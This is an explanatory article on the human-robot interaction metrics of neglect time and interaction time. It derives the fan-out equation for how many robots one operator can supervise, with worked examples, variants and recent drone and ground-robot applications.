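# Neglect time, interaction time and the fan-out equation for supervising several robots

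## One operator, several robots

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once. The term comes from research on human-robot interaction. Designers can calculate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot stays useful while its operator attends to something else, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to make it useful again. An operator can run several robots if each works alone for ten minutes and takes a few seconds to redirect, but only one if it needs constant joystick control.

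Computer scientists at Brigham Young University, chiefly Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed these ideas in the early 2000s. Engineers still use them. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used fan-out to decide how many drones to give each pilot in its study.

### A robot among trees and rocks

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explained neglect with a simple imaginary world. A robot starts in the upper left corner and its target is in the lower right, with trees and rocks in between. The operator gives the robot a compass direction, and it drives that way until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. If the robot also has an odometer, the operator can set how far it should drive before pausing for new instructions.

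This robot is close to the simplest useful one. It moves without steering, can tell when it can go no farther, and has a rough sense of distance, but it still frees its operator for part of the time. Suppose the way to the target has two bends, so that the robot has to drive three straight legs. The operator looks at the map, picks a direction and a distance for the first leg, and sends the robot off. The operator can then do other work until the robot reaches the bend, for a time that depends on the robot's speed and the length of the leg. At the bend the robot stops and waits until the operator comes back, sees where it is, and gives it the next direction. The operator is then free again while the robot drives the second leg.

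The whole trip consists of three cycles of attention and neglect. "Neglect" here means only that the operator's attention is elsewhere, which is what a designer of such robots hopes for.

Trips rarely go this smoothly. The robot may drift left on the first leg, hit a tree and stop long before the bend. If its odometer is inaccurate, the leg ends early or late. An operator cannot know exactly how long a free spell will last, so researchers use averages over many legs.

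The operator can direct a second robot, with its own target, while the first drives its leg. If that goes quickly, the operator returns to the first robot at about the time it reaches its bend, and both robots keep moving nearly all the time. A third and a fourth robot lengthen the operator's round, since each needs its own share of looking, deciding and commanding. With enough robots, the first reaches its bend and stands idle because the operator is still busy with the last. To avoid this, each robot has to manage alone for at least as long as the operator spends on all the others. The fan-out equation uses this condition to calculate how many robots one operator can supervise.

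Two years before the tree-and-rock world, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, compared neglect to a delay in communications. The paper gave signal delays of around 45 minutes for Mars, 5 seconds for the Moon, and half a second between the group's own laptop and its robot. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B also delays control of robot A, though voluntarily. The comparison was useful because engineers already knew a good deal about building machines that cope with late commands. A rover that can avoid obstacles or follow points marked on a map while it waits for a signal can do the same while its operator attends to another robot.

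### The basic terms

*Robot performance* is how well a robot is doing its job at a given moment. In the world of trees and rocks, it is the speed at which the robot approaches its target. For other jobs, the designer picks another measure. Olsen and Goodrich distinguished robot performance from how well the whole task goes, which is usually clear only at the end, and warned that the momentary measure can be badly wrong. A robot may be approaching its target at full speed while driving into a dead end that it will have to back out of.

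The *performance threshold* is the lowest performance the designer will accept. It is easy to choose for the stop-and-wait robot, which is either driving or standing still. Most robots get worse gradually when nobody attends to them, so the designer has to decide how much decline to accept. A lower threshold gives the operator more free time before having to return to the robot, but the robot does poorer work on average.

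Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined *neglect time* as the expected time for which an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below the threshold. "Expected" here means averaged over many occasions. A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also takes longer to reach the target. A slow robot might still be very good if its job were to study the trees and rocks along the way. A neglect time is therefore meaningful only for a particular task and measure of performance.

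Crandall and colleagues defined *interaction time*, the other half of the cycle, as the expected time that a person must interact with a robot to bring it to peak performance. The operator has to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do next, work out which inputs will make it do that, and send them. Olsen and Goodrich judged that in most settings the mental part outweighs the physical part. This makes interaction time hard to measure, because an observer cannot tell whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Performance tends to fall and recover gradually over the cycle, and the shapes of the decline and recovery curves determine the neglect time and interaction time.

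Both times depend on the robot's *autonomy*, the computer control that lets it act for a while without a person, and on its *interface*, the software that shows the operator the robot and its surroundings and sends it instructions. Crandall and colleagues treated the two as one design, which they called an *interaction scheme*. This makes sense because improving one can make the other worse. Rudimentary vision, for example, lets the simple robot steer around a tree, which raises neglect time with little harm. But Olsen and Goodrich also imagined a robot that needs its orders and a description of its world written in formal logic. Such a robot might be able to reason through a long task alone, but its operator might spend so long writing the logic that the extra autonomy brought no benefit.

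The last of the basic terms is *world complexity*, which is how hard the surroundings are for the robot. Among the trees and rocks, it depends on the density of obstacles. The robot drives as long between stops in a much larger area with thousands of obstacles if the density is the same, but it stops sooner if they are closer together. Crandall and colleagues counted branching paths as well as clutter, because both make it less certain that a robot left to itself will do the right thing. Faulty sensors, moving vehicles and rough ground can also add to the difficulty. There is no agreed scale for world complexity, and Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) conceded in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* that estimates of it "can be somewhat subjective". Neglect time still clearly depends on it, so a neglect time measured in an open field does not predict the same robot's neglect time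 in a wood.

### The setting the model assumes

The model has one operator and one or more remote robots. The operator sees the robots and their surroundings only through the interface, and after each period of neglect must work out the current situation again from the screen.

The model also assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, which in the 2005 paper means that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on how another is performing. Two robots driving to separate targets on opposite sides of the map meet this definition. The assumption fails for ten robots that start from the same corner, because they run into each other, and for several robots searching for one lost hiker, because any of them might find the hiker and end the task for the rest. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that all the robots have the same neglect time and the same interaction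 time.

Finally, the operator serves one robot at a time. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) named this style "sequencing" in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, because each robot takes a turn receiving the operator's full attention while the others drive on or wait. In the "playbook" style, the operator gives one broad order to a cluster of robots, which coordinate the details among themselves, so adding a robot to the cluster need not add a turn to the operator's round.

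### The question behind the research

In 2001, Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young described a laptop interface for two small wheeled robots, with several levels of autonomy from joystick driving to free wandering. Their objective was to let a single operator work with multiple robots at a reasonable workload. The paper also contains their first "neglect graph", a sketch of how a robot's effectiveness falls as its operator ignores it. Crandall and Goodrich followed in 2002 with experiments on remote driving. Olsen and Goodrich set out fan-out as a measure in 2003, and the 2005 paper combined these ideas, with formal definitions and a way of measuring neglect time and interaction time on a single robot.

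The meaning of "neglect tolerance" changed between 2003 and 2005. In the 2003 papers it is how well a robot keeps performing when its operator ignores it, and Olsen and Goodrich also used the phrase for the neglect time itself. In the 2005 paper it is the pair of neglect time and interaction time.

The group wanted to know how many remote robots one person can manage, a question that mattered because some existing robots needed more than one person each. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes drones that typically need at least two people, a pilot and a second operator for the cameras and other payload. Search-and-rescue robots also usually need two or more people to run them. Such robots keep people out of danger but don't save labour, and may even require more of it.

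*Teams* reports some researchers' objection that the question is ill-formed where robots serve mainly to gather information. In the drone crew, for example, better autopilots may relieve the pilot, but somebody still has to look at the pictures. Other researchers would instead ask how many people it takes to run a given number of robots efficiently, with robots passing from one person to another as the work demands. Fan-out does not settle either point. It accounts only for the attention needed to run the robots, not for the crew's other work.

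In January 2026, the American military still usually assigned at least one trained operator to each drone for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). Ground robots raise the same staffing problem on a large scale. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reported that Ukrainian ground robots had made more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. In one mission Bidochko described, near Pokrovsk that March, a robot spent 12 hours fetching a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. The robot's neglect time and interaction time determine whether a drive like that occupies an operator for the whole 12 hours or for a few minutes of each hour.

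Some crews have begun to work in a way that resembles Olsen and Goodrich's model. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system for cargo drones in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans a route for every drone. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves. The operator can switch between them with one click, and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. Each drone therefore has a long period of neglect followed by a short period of close attention, and the staggered take-offs should help keep two drones from needing the operator at the same time.

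The American military is also trying the other style of command. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that companies had been demonstrating candidates by November. Operators' attention is still limited, however. In *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force, who told a conference on 1 December that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, and that pilots teamed with drones would need an interface as simple as a phone's.

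## How performance falls under neglect and recovers with attention

Researchers work out neglect time and interaction time from two graphs of a robot's expected performance. The *neglect impact curve* plots performance against the time since the operator stopped attending to the robot, and the *interface efficiency curve* plots it against the time since the operator's attention returned.

Both graphs require a measure of performance at every moment. Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, defined it as the work a robot is doing divided by the work it has the capacity to do. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, applied this to a robot driving through a maze. The robot's score is the speed at which it approaches its goal divided by the speed at which it would approach on the best path at full throttle. A score of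 1 is perfect progress, 0 is no progress, and a negative score means the robot is getting farther away.

### The neglect impact curve

Performance falls most steeply under neglect when the operator drives the robot directly with a joystick. Such a robot can perform very well, but only with constant input. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, found that performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because operators took their hands off the joystick to use the mouse and the robot stopped.

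A fully autonomous robot has a flat curve because it performs equally well whether or not anyone is attending to it. Crandall and colleagues drew this line below the peak for remote driving, but they were describing the state of the art in 2005, and better autonomy could raise it to that peak. The line also stays flat only for a while because, as Crandall and Goodrich noted, people often have to reprogram or re-engineer "so-called fully autonomous" robots.

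Some robots fall between these extremes because they can use an instruction for some time after the operator gives it. A robot told to turn left at the next intersection makes good progress until it has turned, and then needs another command. One with a list of waypoints can go on for longer. The curves for these robots start fairly high and slope downwards. Since the curves for different designs cross, the best design depends on how long the operator will be away. Remote driving may be best for an operator who never looks away, and full autonomy for one who will be gone for an hour.

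Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), who were outside the Brigham Young group, also used these curves. The group's 2001 plots covered four control policies and showed that more autonomous robots lost less performance under neglect. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* fitted those plots into its own model of when a machine should hand decisions to a person. That model represents neglect as a falling probability that the person responds.

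### Why the average curve is smooth

In any single run, the performance of the stop-and-wait robot among the trees and rocks stays at its full value until the robot stops, then drops to zero in a single step.

The slope appears when researchers average many runs, because the robot stops at a different time in each. Olsen and Goodrich assumed that the distance to an obstacle follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Suppose, for example, that the robot drives for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. About 84% of runs are still going after 45 seconds, half after 60 seconds, and about 16% after 75 seconds. If a moving robot scores 1 and a stationary one scores 0, the average performance at each moment equals the percentage of runs still going, so it declines in a smooth S-shaped curve.

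An average of 0.5 on this curve means there is an even chance that the robot has stopped, not that it is driving at half speed. A designer who accepts a threshold of 0.5 accepts that risk each time the operator stays away for 60 seconds. Crandall and colleagues suggested setting the threshold by confidence instead, for example by requiring 90% confidence that the robot will not fail. If stopping counts as failure, this robot's operator would then have to return after about 41 seconds.

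World complexity affects the curve because more runs end early in denser clutter. It can also lower the starting point, because even a robot with its operator's full attention has to slow down and turn more often. Crandall and Goodrich called a design "complexity tolerant" if its performance changes little as the world gets more complex. They also noted that a world may be complex for one robot and simple for another with different abilities.

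The assumption that performance falls under neglect does not hold for some robot swarms. In a swarm, many robots follow simple local rules, and the group behaviour that emerges usually takes time to settle. A new command can disturb the swarm before then. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* uses the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where the operator does better to wait between commands. In these cases, performance may rise early in a period of neglect.

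### The interface efficiency curve

When the operator comes back, performance usually does not improve at once, because the operator first has to find out where the robot is and what has happened to it. During this *switching interval*, the robot still follows its old instructions, so its performance may continue to fall. Once the operator understands the situation and starts giving useful commands, performance climbs and eventually levels off at a peak.

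The interface affects each part of this curve. Crandall and Goodrich imagined an interface that described the obstacles around a robot in text. The switching interval would be long because the operator would have to read the description and build a mental picture before making any plan. Crandall also gave the example of a person flying an aeroplane with a computer mouse. Even an operator who knew where the aeroplane should go might struggle to work out which mouse movements would send it there.

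With remote driving, performance climbs quickly because the robot responds to the joystick as soon as the operator understands the scene. It climbs more slowly with waypoints, because the operator has to place several markers and the robot may have to turn on the spot before it makes progress. In Crandall's experiments, the performance of robots with waypoints kept rising for a few seconds after the operator left, so the peak can come slightly later than the simple theory implies. Crandall and colleagues also noted that an interaction can make a robot's performance worse, in which case the interface efficiency curve falls.

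The climb also depends on how long the operator was away. After a short absence, the robot is still performing fairly well and its orders are probably still good, so a quick check may be enough. After a long absence, it may have stopped or gone the wrong way, in which case performance starts lower and the operator needs a new plan. Crandall's measurements showed this effect only in part. For robots that took one command at a time, the climbs after 10, 20 and 30 seconds of neglect looked much the same from about the fifth second onwards. Robots with waypoints needed clearly more attention after 60 seconds of neglect than after 20 or 40. Crandall attributed this to the robots often having reached the goal by then.

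Crandall wrote the two curves as functions:

- performance under neglect: V_N(t_off, c)
- performance during interaction: V_S(t_on, c, t_N)

Here t_off is the time since the operator left, t_on is the time since the operator returned, c is world complexity, and t_N is the length of the neglect before the current interaction. The neglect curve does not include t_N because Crandall assumed that every interaction brings the robot back to its peak, however long the operator was away. An overworked operator may break this assumption by leaving before the robot reaches its peak. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson warned that their neglect curves might not be accurate for robots that had received too little attention, since the operators in their experiment could spend as long as they liked on each interaction.

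### Joining the curves into a cycle

A robot starts from a standstill, and its operator brings it up to peak performance. When the operator leaves, performance falls along the neglect impact curve. When the operator returns, performance falls a little further during the switching interval, then climbs back to the peak. The cycle then repeats.

The performance threshold determines when the operator has to return to a robot. Crandall and Goodrich stressed that the operator must return some time before performance reaches the threshold, because performance keeps falling while the operator catches up.

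An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a robot's expected performance t seconds after the operator leaves is

p(t) = 0.8 · exp(−t / 40)

so that it starts at 0.8 and loses about 22% of its remaining value every ten seconds. Suppose also that the switching interval is 4 seconds. For a threshold θ, performance reaches the threshold after 40 · ln(0.8 / θ) seconds, and the operator has to return 4 seconds earlier:

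NT = 40 · ln(0.8 / θ) − 4

Interaction times do not follow from this formula, so assume that they are 10 seconds for a threshold of 0.4 and 7 seconds for a threshold of 0.6. Both include the 4 seconds of switching, which leaves 6 seconds to climb from 0.4 to 0.8, or 3 seconds to climb from 0.6 to 0.8. If the climb is a straight line, the results are:

| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
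| Time until performance reaches the threshold | 27.7 s | 11.5 s |
| Neglect time | 23.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Interaction time | 10 s | 7 s |
| Length of the whole cycle | 33.7 s | 14.5 s |
| Share of the operator's time | 30% | 48% |
| Average performance over the cycle | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Choosing the threshold therefore determines neglect time, interaction time and average performance together. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 roughly triples the neglect time and frees much of the operator's attention, but average performance falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Crandall and colleagues described this trade-off in 2003. The right threshold depends on how much the designer values good work from one robot relative to the operator's time, so it cannot be determined from the curves alone.

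The switching interval also limits how high the threshold can be. In this example, performance falls from 0.8 to about 0.72 during 4 seconds of switching alone. Even an operator who looked away and came straight back would let it drop that far, so any threshold above that level leaves no time for neglect.

A more complex world can have the same effect. Suppose heavier clutter makes performance decay four times as fast, with a time constant of 10 seconds instead of 40. A threshold of 0.4 then allows only 2.9 seconds of neglect. With a threshold of 0.6, performance reaches the limit in 2.9 seconds, which is less than the switching interval, so the operator can never leave. In practice, Crandall found that robots that took one command at a time could not be left alone at all in the most complex worlds without their performance falling below the threshold.

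Neglect time and interaction time still leave out part of what the curves contain. Two robots might both take 27.7 seconds to fall to 0.4, one by declining steadily and the other by staying near 0.8 until just before the end. They would have the same neglect time, but the second would do more work. To capture this difference, Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, proposed averaging performance separately over the two parts of the cycle. For the neglected part, the average is

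(1 / NT) · ∫ E[NI(t)] dt, taken from 0 to NT

where E[NI(t)] is the expected performance t seconds after the operator leaves. The formula for the other part has the same form, with interaction time and the interface efficiency curve in their place. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the robot averages about 0.60 while the operator is away and 0.53 while the operator is present. The second figure is lower because the robot is at its worst just when the operator comes back.

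### Where the switching interval belongs

The 2005 paper is ambiguous about whether the switching interval is part of neglect time or interaction time. In the text, Crandall and colleagues ended neglect time when the operator has turned back and "performance again climbs", so it included the switching interval. In their results, however, interaction time was the average time that operators spent with a robot after neglecting it for the length of the neglect time. That time began when the operator turned to the robot, so it included the switching interval too.

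With a threshold of 0.4 in the invented example, following both rules would give a neglect time of 27.7 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. These add up to 37.7 seconds, but the cycle lasts only 33.7, because the sum would count the 4 seconds of switching twice. Subtracting those seconds from interaction time would correct the cycle length but create a worse error, because the robot would seem to need 6 seconds of attention per cycle, or 18% of the operator's time, when it needs 10 seconds, or 30%.

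The operator is busy throughout the switching interval. While studying one robot's camera picture to find out why it has stopped, the operator cannot direct another robot, even though the first robot's performance has not yet improved. Counting this interval as free time would make a designer overestimate how many robots the operator can run, so it is safer to count it as interaction time, as the table does.

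### When the performance score misleads

Slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time without increasing the total work an operator gets from a team. Suppose a stop-and-wait robot drives 60-metre legs at 1 metre per second, and stands still for 10 seconds while its operator sets up each new leg. Its neglect time is 60 seconds. At half the speed, its neglect time is 120 seconds, and its share of the operator's time falls from 14% to 8%. But 10 seconds of attention still produces 60 metres of driving. The operator could look after more of the slow robots, but together they would cover no more ground than fewer fast ones.

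Whether the curve shows this depends on how the designer defines capacity. If the score compares each robot with its own top speed, the slow robot still scores 1 while moving, and it looks better than the fast one because it keeps that score twice as long. If the score compares both robots with the fast one, the slow robot never scores above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would rule it out. Crandall's definition allows either choice, since the capacity can be the robot's own or "some other object's".

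A harder problem is that a robot speeding into a dead end gets a high score. In their maze experiments, Crandall and colleagues avoided this by measuring the distance to the goal along the shortest open route on a map, instead of in a straight line. A robot entering a dead end was then moving away from its goal, so its score turned negative. This method requires a complete map, which experimenters have for a simulated maze but a team sending robots into a collapsed building does not.

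An operator's judgment of a robot's progress can also differ from its score. Olsen and Goodrich reported that people often saw a robot wandering into a dead end and stepped in before the robot detected a problem. Because they stepped in while the robot still appeared to be performing well, they neglected it for less time than the neglect impact curve would predict.

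## Deriving the fan-out equation

Researchers have derived the equation linking fan-out (FO) to neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) either by counting how many other robots an operator can attend to while one robot works alone or by calculating the share of the operator's time each robot takes.

### Fitting other robots into a neglect time

Suppose an operator has several identical robots, each with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 35 seconds. The operator spends 10 seconds on robot 1 and can then leave it for 35 seconds. That is long enough to spend 10 seconds on each of three other robots, with 5 seconds to spare:

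| Robot | Operator attends to it | It needs attention again at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 s | 45 s |
| 2 | 10–20 s | 55 s |
| 3 | 20–30 s | 65 s |
| 4 | 30–40 s | 75 s |

The operator can return to robot 1 at 45 seconds and repeat the round indefinitely. A fifth robot does not fit, because it would occupy the operator from 40 to 50 seconds and leave robot 1 below the performance threshold for 5 seconds. The other robots would wait just as long, since five interactions take 50 seconds and each robot's cycle lasts only 45.

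Crandall and colleagues explained fan-out in this way in 2005. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots that the operator can attend to, and adding 1 includes the original robot:

FO = 1 + NT / IT

For the robots in the table, FO = 1 + 35/10 = 4.5. The number of robots must be whole, so the practical limit is four.

### Attention demand and free time

The same equation follows from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes. Olsen and Goodrich called this share *robot attention demand* (RAD):

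RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

Each robot in the example takes 10 seconds out of every 45, so its attention demand is 22%. A robot that someone drives with a joystick has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 100%.

The rest of the operator's time is *free time*:

free time = 1 − RAD

An operator supervising one robot from the example has 78% of their time free for other robots or other tasks. Olsen and Goodrich imagined an operator who guides a robot through trees and rocks while counting the bullfinches nesting along the way. A better interface might not shorten the trip, because the robot's speed is limited, but it would give the operator time to count more birds.

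The number of robots that would use up all of the operator's time is 1 divided by the attention demand of each:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT

This equals 1 + NT/IT, which is again 4.5 in the example. Four robots take 89% of the operator's time, and five would take 111%.

*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) reached the same expression while trying to keep an operator busy. It describes a way to collect training data with several robot arms, in which planning software carries out some segments of each task and a person demonstrates the others. The person works with one arm while the software gets the rest ready for their next demonstrations. To keep the person supplied with work, the number of arms N has to satisfy

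N ≥ 1 + R_H / R_T

where R_H is the rate at which the person completes demonstrations, and R_T is the rate at which the software completes segments on each arm. If a demonstration takes IT seconds and a planned segment takes NT seconds, R_H / R_T equals NT / IT, so the right-hand side is the fan-out.

Fan-out is therefore both the largest team size at which no robot waits and the smallest at which the operator is never idle. If fan-out is 4.5, no team meets both conditions, because the operator is idle for part of each round with four robots, and the robots wait for part of each round with five.

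The paper also notes that people need breaks. If the operator in the example should be busy for at most 80% of the time, the limit falls to 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, so the operator can run only three robots.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, added up attention demands in much the same way, using measurements from one robot to estimate how busy a person would be with ten. In a test-tube task, the robot worked for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten robots would take about 31% of the person's time. In a disk task, it worked for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of help, so ten would take 8.5%. The paper divided helping time by the robot's working time instead of by the whole cycle, but this makes little difference when robots need so little help. The fan-out equation gives about 33 robots for the test-tube task and 118 for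 the disk task. However, the paper cautioned that its averages do not limit how long a robot might wait or how many might need help at once.

Olsen and Goodrich also used the equations in reverse, because interaction time is hard to observe directly. A designer who knows the neglect time and has measured either free time (FT) or fan-out can calculate

IT = NT · (1 − FT) / FT

or

IT = NT / (FO − 1)

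Both formulas give 10 seconds for the robots in the example. The one that uses fan-out becomes unreliable when fan-out is close to 1. If neglect time is 5 seconds, for instance, a fan-out of 1.1 implies an interaction time of 50 seconds, while a fan-out of 1.2 implies 25 seconds. A small error in measuring fan-out can therefore double or halve the result.

### How the two times affect fan-out

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so halving interaction time has the same effect as doubling neglect time. In the example, reducing interaction time from 10 to 5 seconds gives 1 + 35/5 = 8, and increasing neglect time from 35 to 70 seconds gives 1 + 70/10 = 8. Neither change doubles the original 4.5, because the 1 in the equation stays the same.

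The operator would still work at a different pace with each of these two teams of eight. With the shorter interaction time, the operator would have to switch robots every 5 seconds and would complete a round in 40 seconds. With the longer neglect time, the operator would switch every 10 seconds and complete a round in 80. The equation gives both teams the same fan-out, although the faster pace might be harder to keep up.

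Fan-out rises at a constant rate as neglect time increases, but at an increasing rate as interaction time falls. If interaction time is 10 seconds, every extra 10 seconds of neglect time adds one robot. With a neglect time of 35 seconds, cutting interaction time from 10 to 9 seconds raises fan-out by about 0.4, but cutting it from 5 to 4 seconds raises fan-out by 1.75.

Olsen and Goodrich advised designers who already have their robots to focus on reducing interaction effort, since neglect time depends mainly on what the robot can do. Increasing neglect time may also increase interaction time, as with their imaginary robot that must be given its orders in formal logic. If both times double, fan-out does not change.

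Fan-out also depends on which work the designer counts as interaction. Olsen and Goodrich included re-engineering and reprogramming an autonomous robot to improve its performance. Suppose a robot runs for 100 days after one day of setup, giving it a fan-out of 101. If engineers also spend 49 days reprogramming it before each run, counting that time as interaction lowers fan-out to 3. The lower figure is relevant to someone planning the whole project, and the higher one to an operator who receives the robots ready to use.

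### Fan-out depends on the threshold

Because the performance threshold determines both times, fan-out has no value until the designer chooses one. In the earlier example of a robot whose performance decays exponentially, a threshold of 0.4 gave a neglect time of 23.7 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. A threshold of 0.6 gave 7.5 and 7 seconds. The fan-outs are

- threshold 0.4: FO = 1 + 23.7/10 ≈ 3.4
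- threshold 0.6: FO = 1 + 7.5/7 ≈ 2.1

The same operator can therefore run three of the same robots at one threshold but only two at the other, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

The lower threshold gives a higher fan-out but a lower average performance per robot, so it is not always better. If the robots' work adds up, three robots with an average performance of 0.58 do more in total than two with an average of 0.70 (1.74 compared with 1.40). But a designer may prefer the higher threshold if only two robots are available or if poor performance is dangerous.

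Fan-out is also sensitive to what the designer classifies as neglect time and as interaction time. With the threshold of 0.4, wrongly counting the 4-second switching interval as neglect time would give 1 + 27.7/6, or about 5.6 robots instead of 3.4.

### Activity time and overlap

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used a different form of the equation:

FO = AT / IT

Here AT is *activity time*, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, until it stops or receives another. Activity time can be longer than neglect time because a robot may be working while its operator watches it. For example, an operator who does not trust a robot's odometer may watch to make sure it stops in the right place, and cannot do anything else in the meantime. Olsen and Wood also found activity time easier to measure, since they could record when each simulated robot received a command and when it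 stopped.

The relationship between activity time and neglect time depends on *overlap* (O), the share of interaction time during which the robot is also making progress:

AT = O · IT + NT

Dividing both sides by interaction time gives

FO = O + NT / IT

The only difference from the basic equation is that O replaces the 1. The two formulas agree if the robot works throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the activity-time formula gives a lower figure, and the difference is 1 − O. For robots with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 35 seconds, the results are:

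| Overlap | Activity time | AT / IT | 1 + NT / IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (moves throughout the interaction) | 45 s | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 (moves for half of it) | 40 s | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 (stands still until the operator finishes) | 35 s | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Olsen and Wood gave a car as an example of nearly complete overlap. A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, but the driver can hardly look away. The car's activity time is therefore only slightly longer than its interaction time, and both formulas give a fan-out of about 1.

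A factory robot does no work during setup, so it has no overlap, but it may run for days or months after one day of setup. If it runs for 90 days, the activity-time formula gives 90 robots and the basic equation gives 91, a difference that is unlikely to matter.

The difference matters more when fan-out is low. Suppose a robot stands still for 10 seconds while the operator instructs it and then works for 10 seconds. The basic equation gives a fan-out of 2, but the activity-time formula gives 1. An operator can keep two of these robots in use by alternating between them, but only one is working at any moment. The basic equation includes the robot receiving instructions, while the activity-time formula gives the average number working.

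This average also explains why extra robots stop being useful. Suppose an operator has N robots, which is more than the fan-out. The operator is always busy and returns to each robot every N · IT seconds, and the robot is active for AT seconds of that time. The average number of active robots is therefore

N · AT / (N · IT) = AT / IT

N cancels out, so adding robots does not increase the number at work. This is why Olsen and Wood could estimate fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active. A fractional fan-out such as 4.5 is an average. If the operator has five robots that also work during interactions, each is active for 45 seconds out of every 50, so on average 4.5 are working.

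Researchers define activity time in different ways. *FleetScape* used the formula AT / IT, but defined activity time as the average interval between the interactions that each drone requires. If this interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, it covers the whole cycle of interaction and neglect. The formula then gives the same result as the basic equation, even for a drone that makes no progress while its pilot attends to it.

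### Teams of different robots

A single fan-out figure is not enough for a team of different robots, because fan-out depends on which robots the designer adds. The designer can instead test whether one operator can manage a particular team. The 2003 and 2005 papers on predicting team performance used different tests.

In 2003, Crandall and colleagues required the robots' attention demands to add up to no more than 1:

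RAD₁ + RAD₂ + … + RADₙ ≤ 1

The reason is that the operator cannot spend more than 100% of the time on robots. In 2005, Crandall and colleagues instead required each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. For every robot i in the team,

NTᵢ ≥ the sum of the interaction times of all the other robots

For identical robots, both tests give the same limit as the fan-out equation. For different robots, they can disagree. Suppose a team consists of these two robots:

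| | Interaction time | Neglect time | Attention demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 s | 10 s | 50% |
| Robot B | 20 s | 60 s | 25% |

The attention demands add up to 75%, so the team passes the 2003 test and the operator seems to have a quarter of the time free. But robot B needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, and the operator can leave robot A for only 10. Robot A therefore spends 10 seconds below its threshold whenever the operator attends to robot B, and the team fails the 2005 test.

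The operator could manage this team by splitting each interaction with robot B into two 10-second parts and returning to robot A in between. This works only if interruptions add no time. The operator would probably need some time to remember what robot B was doing, which would increase robot B's total interaction time.

Any team that passes the 2005 test also passes the 2003 test. If each robot can wait while the operator attends to all the others, each robot's cycle is at least as long as the sum of all the interaction times. Its attention demand is therefore no more than its interaction time divided by that sum. These fractions add up to 1 across the team, so the attention demands add up to no more than 1.

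However, the 2005 test can be too strict for teams of three or more, because the operator does not have to visit every robot equally often. Suppose robot C has an interaction time of 5 seconds and a neglect time of 15 seconds, while robots D and E each have an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 100 seconds. The team fails the test because C cannot wait 20 seconds while the operator attends to both D and E. But the operator can repeatedly visit the robots in the order C, D, C, E, so that C waits only 10 seconds between visits and D and E wait only 20.

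With fixed times and no interruptions, passing the 2003 test is necessary for a team to be manageable, and passing the 2005 test is sufficient. If a team passes only the 2003 test, the designer has to look for a workable order of visits.

Both papers used their tests to choose among designs. A robot might have several levels of autonomy, each with a range of thresholds and corresponding neglect and interaction times. Crandall and colleagues searched the combinations that passed the test for the one with the best expected team performance. That combination may set a lower threshold for one robot to give the operator more time for another.

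### Assumptions behind the equation

The basic equation assumes that the robots are identical and independent, and that the operator serves one at a time. It also assumes that neglect time and interaction time stay at their averages, that interaction time does not depend on the number of robots, and that every robot has useful work to do. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a task with only two targets needs no more than two robots, however many the operator could run.

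If robots depend on one another, their individual neglect times may be misleading. Suppose two robots have to push a box together, and each can follow an order for 35 seconds. The first to receive its order cannot make progress until the operator has also instructed the other. The operator then has to attend to them as a pair, so fitting interactions into each robot's separate neglect time gives the wrong fan-out.

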